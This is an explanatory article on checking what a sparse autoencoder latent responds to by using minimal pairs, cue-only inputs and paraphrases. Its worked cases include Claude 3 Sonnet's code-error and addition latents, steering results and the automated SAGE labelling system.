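# Testing what a sparse autoencoder latent responds to with hand-constructed prompts and minimal pairs

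## Latents, labels and minimal pairs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to represent a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few active units, out of many thousands or millions. Each unit is called a latent, though many papers call it a "feature". After training, latents are identified only by number. To interpret one, somebody has to look at the text on which it becomes active and write a label that describes what that text has in common, such as "errors in code" or "the Golden Gate Bridge".

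A label is a hypothesis that is fairly easy to test. The tester writes new inputs by hand, changes one thing at a time, and checks whether the latent switches on and off where the label predicts. How much the label's accuracy matters depends on how the SAE is used. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified beforehand. In that use, the label is the finding, so if the label is wrong, the finding is too.

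### From text to activation

A language model reads text as tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. At each of its layers the model holds one vector x per token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that carries what the model has computed about that token in its context. These numbers are the model's internal activations. An SAE takes x from one chosen layer and computes a second, much longer list f, with one entry per latent. In the form that Han, Xu and colleagues give in *SAGE* (2025), with simpler letters, the encoder is

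f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Subtracting b recentres the vector. W is a grid of learned weights with one row per latent, and multiplying a row by the recentred vector gives a single score, which is high when the vector points in the direction that the latent picks out. The latent's own entry in c shifts that score up or down. ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero. With a score of 5 and a shift of −2, the activation is 3; with a score of 1.5 and the same shift, the sum is −0.5 and the activation is 0. A latent is on at a token when its activation there is above zero, and off otherwise. (In a TopK SAE it must also rank among the k highest scores on that input.)

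A decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its activation, to rebuild x. Training penalises poor reconstruction and, in the common design, total activation, which pushes most entries of f to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active at a given token. The training objective doesn't refer to concepts, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each latent responds to.

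### Where labels come from

Researchers usually label a latent by running a large corpus through the model, recording where the latent is active, and reading the passages with the highest activations, called its top examples. Templeton and colleagues illustrate each latent with passages from its top 20 inputs. When there are millions of latents, researchers have a language model read the passages instead. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent to Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens marked, and asked for a description. They put the cost at $200 per million latents. Labels based only on top examples were specific but often failed on the latent's weaker activations, while labels based on passages spread evenly over the whole range of activation strengths could be too broad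 to mean much.

Attributes often occur together in ordinary text, which makes it hard to tell which one a latent responds to. Among twenty passages in which someone apologises, most would contain the word "sorry", most would be in the first person, many would come from dialogue, and nearly all would mention some mishap. Each of those descriptions fits the list about as well as "apologies" does. A list of passages that activate the latent also includes none where it stays off, so it can't show that a label is too broad. Because several labels can fit the same passages, Han and colleagues' system writes four candidate labels from the same ten top examples before it tests any of them.

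*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how misleading top examples can be. The paper predates SAEs for language models, so it studied single neurons of BERT, an older language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages opened with a date, and those from a collection of novels described people pulling things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Each list on its own seemed to show clearly what the neuron responded to. Across 25 neurons and four corpora, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

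With SAEs, the results still depend on which examples are sampled. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored automatic labels for SAE latents in two models, then repeated the scoring with a new random sample of examples from the same corpus. On three of their four measures, the ten best-scoring latents from one sample overlapped with the ten from another about as much as expected by chance.

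Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 SAE studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and class a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. Stronger support requires hard negatives, which are inputs that resemble the positive cases but lack the property. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi similarly argue in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and that sentences close to the activating ones are better at revealing this. A corpus may hold few such sentences for a given label, but researchers can write their own.

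### The minimal pair

Test prompts can be written as minimal pairs, a tool from linguistics. In phonology, a minimal pair is two words that differ in meaning and in only one sound, such as "let" and "lit", which show that English treats the two vowels as distinct. Mid-twentieth-century phonologists used such pairs to work out the sound systems of languages new to them. Grammarians use minimal pairs of sentences, such as "The cats annoy Tim", which is acceptable, and "The cats annoys Tim", which is not. Only the verb ending differs.

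Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, turned grammatical minimal pairs into a test for language models, with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and the rarity of its words, the two sentences in a pair have equal length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. Templates produced the sentences, and some are odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"). Warstadt and colleagues argue that this oddness cannot explain a difference within a pair because both sentences share it. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) nevertheless criticizes the sentences for their low structural variety and implausible meanings. When minimal pairs are used to test latents, shared oddness also cancels within a pair, but a latent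 whose label came from natural prose may behave differently on sentences that nobody would write.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, applied a related idea to test questions from ten existing datasets. Experts made small edits that typically changed the right answer, and models did worse on the edited questions, by up to 25% in some cases. The experts wrote their edits without looking at a model's output, because doing so would bias the edits towards that model's quirks. A contrast set can reveal a model's errors but cannot confirm that the model is reliable, since nobody can write every nearby input.

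A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one attribute and are otherwise as alike as possible. Researchers test a latent by measuring its activation on each input.

### Three tests of a label

A removal edit takes the labelled attribute out of a sentence and keeps the rest. If the label is right, the latent should switch off. In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) make such edits for grammatical properties. To remove the passive, for example, they replace "is eaten" with "eats", changing the smallest unit they can while keeping the sentence's content. If the latent does switch off, that is evidence against every rival label that names something still present in the edited sentence, such as the topic, the style or a remaining word. But a removal edit usually also removes the concept's characteristic wording, so it can't show whether the latent responds to the concept or to the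 wording.

A cue is a surface feature, such as a word or phrase, that often accompanies a concept but is not the concept itself. A cue-only input contains the cue without the concept, so it can help show which of the two a latent responds to. It should activate a latent for the cue but not one for the concept.

A meaning-preserving rewrite, such as a paraphrase or translation, keeps the concept but changes the wording, so a latent for the concept should stay active and a latent for the wording should turn off. Whether a latent has to pass this test depends on what its label describes. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a latent for a grammatical contrast should follow that contrast across different vocabulary, while a latent for a word need not stay active when the word is removed.

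This invented example shows how the tests work together. Suppose a latent is labelled "apologies", but a sceptic proposes that it responds to the word *sorry* instead.

| Input | Test | "Apologies" predicts | "The word *sorry*" predicts | Invented activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am sorry I am late | starting sentence | on | on | 8.1 |
| I am late | removal edit | off | off | 0 |
| a sorry sight | cue-only input | off | on | 7.4 |
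| please forgive my delay | meaning-preserving rewrite | on | off | 0.2 |

The starting sentence cannot separate the two labels, because it is an apology and contains the word. The removal edit cannot separate them either, but the latent's zero activation on "I am late" does rule out "lateness" and "statements in the first person", since that sentence is still about lateness and in the first person.

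The latent's activation on "a sorry sight" is 7.4, or 91% of its value on the original apology, even though nobody is apologising. This contradicts the label "apologies". The rewritten prompt, "please forgive my delay", also contradicts the broader label "apologies, and also the word *sorry*", which fits the first three readings. The prompt is an apology, so the latent should be active under that label, but its activation is 0.2, about 2% of the original value.

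Running the rewrite without the cue-only input would not have ruled out another compromise, "apologies that use the word *sorry*". That label correctly predicts the readings for the starting sentence, the removal edit and the rewrite, and fails only on "a sorry sight". Both inputs are needed to rule out both compromises, and "the word *sorry*" is the only label considered so far that gets all four readings right.

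This label is still only the best so far. The latent might respond to "sorry" only when it is used as an adjective, or it might also respond to other words for pitiful things. "The word *sorry* has five letters" would test the first possibility, and "a pitiful sight" would test the second.

### Reading the activation

The table gives one number per input, but an SAE gives a latent one value per token, so the tester has to decide how to reduce those values to one. Most current language models process text from left to right, so the vector at a token reflects only the text up to that point. In "I am sorry I am late", the vector at "sorry" does not reflect the words "I am late". A latent for apologies might activate only later, once the text makes clear that the sentence is an apology, and a tester who looked only at "sorry" would miss it.

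Taking the maximum over all tokens avoids that mistake, and Jing and colleagues report maximum activations for their sentences. But the maximum is biased too, since a longer text gives the latent more chances to fire for an unrelated reason. The mean is worse for short prompts. Suppose that every word in the invented example is one token and that the latent is on only at "sorry". Then the mean is 8.1/6 = 1.35 for "I am sorry I am late" and 7.4/3 = 2.47 for "a sorry sight". The second prompt now scores higher, only because it is half as long. It is often necessary to exclude the first position too. Paulo and colleagues discarded activations on the start-of-text token for the Gemma models when writing labels, because they had heard that training had skipped that token.

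The result also depends on the threshold for counting a latent as on. If any activation above zero counts, the 0.2 in the last row does too, and "apologies" passes the rewrite test. Few people would accept that reading when a row above shows 8.1, and some evidence supports ignoring faint activations. Templeton and colleagues found that latents match their labels less well as activation weakens. For example, their Golden Gate Bridge latent is weakly on for other San Francisco landmarks. They expect very weak activations to mean little. But a tester who picks the threshold after seeing the readings can make almost any label pass, so the tester should choose it before the test and include the raw values in the results.

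Length and position should also match within each pair. "I am late" is three words shorter than the sentence it came from, and "late" has moved from sixth place to third, so either change could in principle have contributed to the drop to zero. "I am sure I am late" is a better removal edit because it takes out the apology and keeps every other word where it was. Length should be matched in tokens, since a rare word can split into several. Even BLiMP matches length only in vocabulary entries, where "drop by" counts as one. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a token length. When they pooled the groups, differences between groups typically accounted for most of the measured association between a latent and the model's output.

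One pair gives one comparison. Measures computed over many pairs turn such comparisons into rates.

### What activates a latent and what it does

Every test so far changes the input and measures the latent's activation, so none shows how changing the activation would affect the model's output. Even if the invented latent does respond to the word "sorry", raising its activation might make a model apologise, make it write "sorry" more often, or have no noticeable effect.

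Templeton and colleagues separate the claim that the concept is present in the text whenever the latent is on from the claim that intervening on the latent changes the model's behaviour in the matching way. Testing the second claim requires steering, which means setting the latent to a chosen value while the model runs and observing its output. *SAEExplainer* (2026) scores each label on both claims. For the input score, a language model writes texts from the label and the scorer checks whether they activate the latent. For the output score, a judge compares text produced while steering that latent with text produced while steering random ones.

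Evidence from association can disagree badly with evidence from intervention. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They had ranked latents by how closely their activations tracked the model's output over many prompts. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely moved the probability. Setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403, although the edit to the model's activations was only a quarter as large. They picked this example afterwards to illustrate the contrast, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. But across four pairings of a model with an SAE, predictions from association got the direction of the change right in only 17–35% of the cases where zeroing a latent had any effect.

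In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored latents separately for how well they capture patterns in the input and how intelligibly they affect the output, and found that latents rarely score high on both. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that leads the model to write words related to reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, except that such a word is likely to come next. A tester who looked only at what activates this latent could write many careful minimal pairs and still miss its effect on the output, which is the simplest way to describe it.

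## The code-error and addition latents of Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues published an early example of testing labels by hand in May 2024. They expected a model as large as Claude 3 Sonnet to have latents for subtler things than topics and landmarks, and they looked for them in computer code, where people can say exactly what is correct. One latent, 1M/1013764, seemed to respond to errors in code, and another, 1M/697189, to functions that add numbers. Each name gives the size of the SAE followed by the number of the latent. Both latents belong to the million-latent SAE, the smallest of the three, which takes the model's activity halfway through its layers as input.

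### Ruling out rivals to "errors in code"

The first prompt was a transcript of somebody typing Python into a terminal:

```
>>> def add(left, right):
...     return left + rihgt
>>> add(1, 2)
```

The first line defines a function with two inputs, "left" and "right", but the next line uses "rihgt", which doesn't exist, so running the function produces an error message instead of 3. Latent 1M/1013764 became active at the misspelling and stayed active almost continuously. The label "errors in code" fits this result, but so do "Python bugs", "typos", "typos in code" and "the letters *rihgt*". The researchers seem to have found the latent with this prompt, in which case the label was based on the prompt and the same prompt can't count as a test of it.

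Templeton and colleagues then put the same misspelling into functions written in C and in Scheme, a language with a very different syntax. The latent fired on both, which rules out the label "Python bugs". It could easily have failed to fire, since they found that latents for Python syntax carried over to related languages such as Java but not to distant ones such as Haskell. The code-error latent was their only concrete example of one that worked across many languages. But every prompt so far contained "rihgt", so the tests had not ruled out any of the labels about misspelling.

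The next input was a request in English for help with walking directions, which included the words "turn rihgt". The latent did not activate. This is a cue-only input, because it has the typo but no program for the typo to break. Since the researchers reused the same misspelling, the result counts against both "typos" and "the letters *rihgt*", but is consistent with "typos in code". The comparison is loose, though, because the subject and layout also changed. The request was also formatted as a chat with an assistant, which the SAE's training text did not include, and that alone might have kept the latent off. A misspelling in a comment inside the Python program would have been a closer match.

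To test "typos in code", the researchers tried two errors without typos, `1 / 0`, which divides by zero, and `repeat("hello", -1)`, which calls a function to print a message minus one times. The latent fired on both, which neither "typos in code" nor "undefined names" can explain. The call to `repeat` is also weak evidence against "code that produces an error message", because Python runs the loop zero times and prints nothing, though Claude may have expected an error message.

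The tests so far had not ruled out "errors in code" or some broader labels, such as "anything odd in code". The researchers also looked through passages from their corpus that activated the latent. They found programs that added text to a number, wrote to an invalid memory address, asserted that 1 equals 2, or exited with a code that signals failure. Several of the top examples appear to fail deliberately, so "errors" has to cover intended failures as well as mistakes. One function is named `thisFunctionCrashes`, and another program contacts a web address that starts with "wrong.host". Because names like `thisFunctionCrashes` also describe the failure in words, these examples don't show how much the latent depends on the wording.

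Templeton and colleagues concluded that the latent represents a wide variety of code errors. They declined to claim that it covers all of them, and suspected that many other latents represent different kinds. They noted that their prompts showed only that the latent responds to bugs, not that it affects what the model does.

### The same name for two functions

The tests of the addition latent, 1M/697189, are closer to true minimal pairs. The researchers defined a function called `bar`, a common placeholder name that doesn't indicate what a function does. In one prompt it returned `x + y`, and in another it returned `x * y`. When the program later called `bar`, the latent fired on the name only in the prompt where the function added.

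The function is named `bar` in both prompts, which matters because the researchers read the latent at that name. If they had compared a function called `add` with one called `multiply`, a latent for the word "add" would have given the same result. Since the name is the same, the difference must come from the definition, where a single character changes. Length and position also match.

That character could still be the explanation, since a latent for "names of functions whose definition contains a plus sign" would pass. The next pair addresses this. Both prompts defined `foo` to add and `goo` to multiply, then defined `bar` to call one of them:

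| Definition of `bar` | What `bar` does | Latent at `bar` |
|---|---|---|
| `return foo(x, y)` | adds | on |
| `return goo(x, y)` | multiplies | off |

The prompts differ by only one letter. Each contains both a plus sign and a multiplication sign, and the definition of `bar` contains neither. This rules out the labels "plus sign somewhere in the prompt" and "plus sign in the function's own definition", and leaves labels that depend on what the function computes.

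The label "addition or subtraction" would fit these examples as well as "addition" does, because multiplication was the only contrast. A version of `bar` that returns `x - y` would test the broader label. Python also uses the plus sign to join pieces of text, so the latent might respond to joining too. `foo` was the adding function in both prompts of the second pair, so the researchers could have swapped the definitions of `foo` and `goo` to check whether the name `foo` mattered.

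### Steering the two latents

Templeton and colleagues ran separate steering experiments to test whether the latents affect the model's output. They set the code-error latent to three times its highest recorded activation while Claude read a correct version of the `add` function. Claude continued the transcript with an invented error message about Python being unable to add two integers. They then gave it the misspelt version and set the latent to minus five times its maximum. Claude gave the answer 3, as if the bug were not there. When they added another prompt symbol at the end to signal a new line of code, Claude rewrote the function with the correct spelling, although this result was sensitive to details of the prompt.

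The test of the addition latent used a function that multiplied 1 by 2. Claude normally gave the right answer, 2. With the latent set to five times its maximum activation, Claude answered 3 and said that the function returned the sum of its inputs. The numbers were well chosen, because 2 and 2 would have given 4 whether added or multiplied.

These results support both labels, but the settings were far outside the latents' normal range. Activations are never negative, so a setting of minus five times the maximum never occurs in ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues say they usually had to leave the normal range to get interesting results, perhaps because related latents tend to be active together and they were changing only one. The experiments therefore show the effects of extreme settings, but are weaker evidence of what the latents do at their usual strength.

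### Gaps in the design

The order of the prompts is the best part of the code-error tests. Each prompt tests a label that the previous results had not ruled out, so a handful of inputs eliminates several labels. But the researchers show only one or two examples per step, and they mention "a number of other examples" without saying how many they tried or whether any failed. They also both proposed the label and chose the inputs, and they could stop once they had ruled out the alternatives they had thought of. They mostly report whether the latent activated, using coloured highlighting instead of numbers, so a reader can't tell whether `1 / 0` activated it as strongly as "rihgt" did.

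The researchers also leave out the most obvious removal edit, which is to correct the spelling of "right" in the `add` function. They used the correctly spelled program for steering but give no activation for the whole program. The correctly written text before the misspelling is a partial substitute.

Three pairs that Templeton and colleagues did not report would help to separate "errors in code" from its remaining rivals:

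| First input | Second input | "Errors in code" predicts | Rival | Rival predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `add` returns `left + right` | `add` returns `left - right` | off, then on | "code that produces an error message" | off both times |
| `print(1 / 0)` | `print("1 / 0")` | on, then off | "code that mentions an error" | on both times |
| `add(left, right)` returns `left + rihgt` | `add(left, rihgt)` returns `left + rihgt` | on, then off | "anything odd in code" | on both times |

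In the first pair, the subtracting version runs without an error but returns the wrong number. In the second, the quotation marks turn the division into a string, which Python prints without evaluating it. The last pair repeats the misspelling in the function's definition, so the name exists and the program works. As with `bar`, the tester can compare the latent's activation on the same word in an identical line, since only the definition above it has changed.

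"Anything odd in code" is worth testing as an explanation of what activates Claude's latent, though a finding from another model doesn't make it likely. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked for latents in Gemma-2-2b that predict whether the model is about to write code that fails. The best predictor of failure mainly raised the probability of words such as "None", along with some foreign-language words, and they describe it as an anomaly detector. However, those words show what the latent promotes in the output, not what text activates it. The latent was also a weak predictor, ranking a failing case above a working one only about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%.

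More examples would help, but only if each pair isolates the attribute in the label. Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, used 740 pairs of Java functions, each with a buggy version and a repaired one. They ran the pairs through SAEs for two small models and ranked each latent j by its average absolute difference:

Δⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ |fⱼ(buggyᵢ) − fⱼ(repairedᵢ)|

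Here N is the number of training pairs and fⱼ is the latent's activation. The absolute value discards the direction of the change. A latent that rises by 2 in half the pairs and falls by 2 in the other half scores 2, the same as one that is always 2 higher on the buggy version, though only the second would deserve the label "bugs".

Melo and colleagues then trained classifiers on the top-ranked latents. Their best F1 score, which combines how many bugs a classifier finds with how often the functions it flags are actually buggy, was 0.89 on one of the three datasets. On another, the best score was 0.67, which a classifier would also get by calling every function buggy when half of them are. The classifiers used many latents together, so even the higher score can't support a label for any one of them. The pairs would still be useful for testing a single latent. In one, the buggy function adds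 a slash to a database address even when no database name follows, which is the kind of silent error that the handmade prompts barely test.

### Weak activations

Soon after Templeton and colleagues' paper appeared, a forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, criticised naming latents after their strongest examples. Its main case was the Golden Gate Bridge latent, whose name the author compared to calling water "the drowning liquid". The author estimated by eye from Anthropic's graph that the label described less than 10% of the latent's activations, and that the typical text on which it was active had nothing to do with the bridge.

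The post applies the same argument to the code-error latent. If engineers shut an AI system down whenever this latent fired too much, and it also fired weakly on plenty of correct code, they would get constant false alarms. If they raised the threshold, they would miss some real errors. This is a fair objection to using the label for an alarm, but the post gives no measurements for this latent. Anthropic's graphs of how well labels fit at each activation strength covered four other latents.

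Templeton and colleagues had already suggested several reasons why labels fit less well at low activations. A latent's activation might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present. A latent might respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ones. The SAE might separate concepts imperfectly, or overlapping latents might interfere with each other. Finally, the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows up only at low activations. Only the last explanation would support the critic's point, and the paper does not establish which is correct.

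Their main defence was that the largest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. They had also found that setting weak activations to zero could make latents fit their labels better without making the SAE's reconstructions much worse. A commenter on the forum post made a similar argument and proposed weighting each activation by its size. Suppose a latent is active on 100 tokens, with an activation of 9 on the 10 that match its label and 0.5 on the other 90. The label covers 10% of the activations by count but 67% by weight (90 out of 135). The commenter accepted that small activations still matter somewhat, since removing them makes the model's predictions worse.

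*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same pattern in a text classifier, where one latent activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on text about international conflict in general.

The dispute makes the missing numbers more important for the code-error latent. An activation on `repeat("hello", -1)` close to the latent's maximum would strongly support the label, but one at only a few percent of the maximum might be little evidence for it.

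### When the label misses the effect

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues warned that a latent's effects might differ from what its activations suggest, though they had seen no evidence of this. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, report such a case in Gemma-2-2B-it, a small chat model. They argue that researchers usually check a label by steering one latent at one strength, and that other strengths can reveal a different effect.

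The label for their latent, number 3997, is based on its top examples and describes statements in which the model disclaims having human feelings or compares itself with humans. They steered the latent by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activity at every token, and asked open-ended questions such as what topics the model found fascinating. Steering against the latent's direction reduced the share of answers containing a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1%, as the label would suggest. But it also raised the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, which the label gives no reason to expect. The text remained fluent, with almost the same variety of words as before.

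A similar latent in Qwen3-1.7B gave a less clear result. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered the model towards the latent's direction, which should have produced more disclaimers. Instead, the disclaimer rate dropped from 87.5% to 34.4%, and the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. But only 12 of 96 answers at that setting passed their checks for repetition and word variety, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, so much of the change may be due to damage to the model's writing.

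Neither case shows that the latents respond to something other than disclaimers. Nor does either count against Claude's code-error latent, whose steering results matched its label at the two strengths reported. The cases do suggest testing more strengths before accepting such a match. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen can't tell how often labels go wrong in this way. They screened 50 latents in Qwen and found no further convincing case, but Qwen's writing was already breaking down at the strengths needed to change its style. They also based their labels on the models' answers to the study's own prompts, so top examples from a larger corpus might have revealed the "we" voice before any steering.

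## The "can't" and "lock" latents, and the danger of testing only expected cases

Writing prompts by hand, as Templeton and colleagues did for Claude, is too slow for an SAE with thousands of latents. Han and colleagues automated this with SAGE, a system in which GPT-5 proposes labels for a latent, writes texts to test them, and revises the labels after seeing the activations. Some of the labels are very exact. But SAGE mostly tests a label with inputs that should activate the latent, and such tests miss one common kind of mistake.

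### How SAGE works

SAGE starts from a latent's top ten examples on Neuronpedia, a public website that shows latents with their activating passages and automatic labels. GPT-5 reads the examples and writes four candidate labels. It is instructed to write specific claims, such as "English -tion suffixes" instead of "English words", and at least one negative control, a claim about what should not activate the latent.

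For each candidate, GPT-5 writes a text that should strongly activate the latent if the candidate is right. SAGE feeds the text to the model under study and measures the activation. GPT-5 then makes one of four decisions:

| Decision | Result of the test | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | strong activation, as the label predicts | the label stands |
| Reject | repeated tests bring little activation or contradict the label | SAGE drops the label |
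| Refine | the activation partly matches | GPT-5 rewrites the label and the test |
| Refute | the activation contradicts the label | GPT-5 keeps the label and writes a different test |

"Refute" is a misleading name because the label is kept. Keeping the label after one surprising result is reasonable, since the test text may have been a poor example of it, but doing so also gives a wrong label more chances to pass.

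The loop ends when GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every candidate, or when SAGE reaches its turn limit. GPT-5 then reviews the evidence, requests more tests if it finds gaps, and merges the accepted labels into one description. If several accepted labels don't overlap, the description lists them as separate meanings of the same latent.

### What the tests found

Neuronpedia labeled latent 24625, at layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, as English negative contractions with "n't". (The latent belongs to a transcoder, a close relative of an SAE that learns to predict the output of part of a layer from its input.) SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", and the activation was zero for both. The latent did fire on "can't", at the ending that follows "can". All three words are negative and end the same way, so neither negation nor the ending alone can explain the difference. SAGE's final label was the ending of "can't".

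Another label, "not being able to do something", is still possible. Testing the word "cannot" would distinguish between the two labels, because it has the same meaning as "can't" but no apostrophe. Han and colleagues give no result for it.

Latent 5125, at layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B, responds to programming locks, which make one part of a program wait while another part uses shared data. It fired on Python's `RLock`, a C++ `mutex` and Java's `synchronized`, but stayed at its baseline on "He turned the lock on the door." The door sentence is a cue-only input, with the word *lock* but not the programming concept, so it rules out the explanation that the latent responds to the word itself. The Java example also suggests this, because `synchronized` refers to the mechanism without containing the word, although the surrounding code might have contained it.

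However, unlike the other inputs, the door sentence is neither code nor about threads (the parts of a program that run side by side). It therefore can't help us choose between Neuronpedia's label, which covers any mention of coordinating threads, and SAGE's, which covers only code. The sentence "Both threads were waiting for the same lock" would help, because it describes the programmer's kind of lock in ordinary prose. So would `door.lock()`, which is code about a door.

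Neuronpedia labeled a latent in Gemma-2-9B-it as mentions of Java exceptions, especially `IllegalArgumentException`, which a Java function often raises when it receives a value it can't use. SAGE found that the latent depends on spelling. It responds to the string "IllegalArgument", weakly to "Exception" beside it, and modestly to "Illegal". If that is right, the latent is quite unlike Claude's code-error latent, which fired on errors with no wording in common. Python's `ValueError` would be a good further test, because Python programs raise it in much the same situation.

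SAGE's most convincing tests used near misses. One of its labels for another Qwen latent covers the words "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", and excludes "Amsterdam" and "hamster". All five contain the letters "mst", so the last two count against the simplest explanation, that the latent responds to any word containing those letters.

### Too broad and too narrow

The label "contractions with n't" was too broad for the Qwen latent, and SAGE discovered this by testing different contractions that fit the label. Testing ten sentences with "can't" would not have revealed the problem. But if a label is too narrow, testing only inputs that fit it won't reveal the mistake, however varied they are.

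The classic demonstration comes from psychology. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 young adults that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. The rule was that the numbers increase, but participants had to discover this by proposing other sets of three numbers and being told whether each set followed it. Many people start with a guess such as "even numbers that go up in twos" and propose 8, 10, 12. Every set that fits this guess also follows the rule, so testing only such sets can't show that the guess is too narrow. Proposing 1, 2, 7 would show this, because it follows the rule but doesn't fit the guess. Only six participants found the rule without first announcing a wrong one.

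Psychologists often described this behaviour as confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, instead explained it as a positive test strategy, a tendency to test cases that people expect to have the property in question. Such a test can still refute a hypothesis, because the case may turn out not to have the property. The strategy is often a good one, especially when the property is rare.

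Latents are rare in this sense. Suppose a latent is active on 1% of the passages in a corpus, its label also fits 1%, and half of the passages that fit the label activate the latent. A tester who picks a random passage that fits the label has a 50% chance of exposing the error by finding that the latent is inactive. Among passages that don't fit the label, the latent is active on only 0.5 of every 99, or about one in 200, so the tester would need about 137 random passages to have the same chance of exposing the error. It therefore makes sense for SAGE to begin with positive tests.

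The strategy fails when everything that fits the label also activates the latent, as in Wason's task. The table shows the activations that three possible latents would produce for an invented label, "bugs in Python".

| What the latent responds to | Python with a misspelt name | Python that divides by zero | C with a misspelt name |
|---|---|---|---|
| bugs in Python | on | on | off |
| misspelt names in Python | on | off | off |
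| bugs in any language | on | on | on |

The misspelt Python program activates all three latents, so it doesn't distinguish between them. A Python program that divides by zero shows that the label is too broad if the latent responds only to misspelt names. If the latent responds to bugs in any language, a tester could write many buggy Python programs without finding out. The C program would show this, but someone who believed the label would have little reason to try it.

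The same could be true of "can't". If the Qwen latent also fired on "cannot", every sentence with "can't" would still support SAGE's label. The tests of "won't" and "don't", which fall outside that label, provide some evidence that the label isn't too narrow. But GPT-5 tried those words only because it was also testing a broader label.

### What SAGE's scores reward

Han and colleagues evaluated SAGE on Qwen3-4B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-OSS-20B. They took ten random latents from each of four layers in each model, 120 in all, and used GPT-5 in every role. For comparison, GPT-5 also wrote labels by Neuronpedia's method, from the same top examples but without testing.

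Their main measure is generative accuracy. A language model reads only the label and writes sentences that should activate the latent. A sentence succeeds if its highest activation exceeds half of the highest value in the ten top examples. Predictive accuracy works the other way round. A language model reads the label and predicts the activation at each token of new passages, and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured values. These were the results at layer 23:

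| Model | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Generative accuracy rose at every layer of every model. This is good evidence that Neuronpedia's labels were often too broad or wrong, since sentences that fit them usually failed to activate the latent. It is much weaker evidence that SAGE's labels are complete. Suppose a latent responds equally to "can't", "cannot" and "unable to". With the label "can't", all ten test sentences would activate it, for a score of 1.0. With the label "not being able to do something", the model might write seven sentences with those phrases and three with "powerless", for a score of 0.7. The narrower label scores higher even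 though it misses two of the three triggers.

Predictive accuracy can penalise that mistake, because its passages come from a corpus and cover high, medium and low activations. A label that describes only "can't" would wrongly predict no activation on a passage where "cannot" activates the latent. SAGE's advantage in predictive accuracy was usually small. At layer 11 of Qwen3-4B, generative accuracy nearly doubled, from 0.12 to 0.23, while predictive accuracy stayed at 0.65. That pattern would appear if the labels had become more useful for writing text that activates a latent without describing the latent more accurately. But each figure averages only ten latents, and the two scores measure such different things that comparing them can't show whether this happened.

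SAGE's rule for accepting a label has the same bias as generative accuracy, because a strong activation on a text that fits the label is enough. GPT-5 writes the labels, the tests and the verdicts. It can't invent a success, because SAGE measures the activation, but its tests may leave out the same possibilities as its labels. SAGE describes the "can't" latent as robust to changes in spelling, punctuation and line breaks, so GPT-5 apparently ran several tests on different ways of writing "can't", all of which fit the label.

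*SAEExplainer* uses a similar score to train a model that labels latents. The model writes six candidate labels for a latent, and a second model writes four texts from each. A label's score is the highest activation that any of its four texts produces, and training pushes the first model towards high-scoring labels. Since only the highest activation counts, a label that names one strong trigger can score higher than one that describes everything the latent responds to. When the number of candidates rose from two to ten, the labels became better at activating their latents but worse at describing the effects of steering. *SAEExplainer* suggests that choosing labels by activation had narrowed their meaning.

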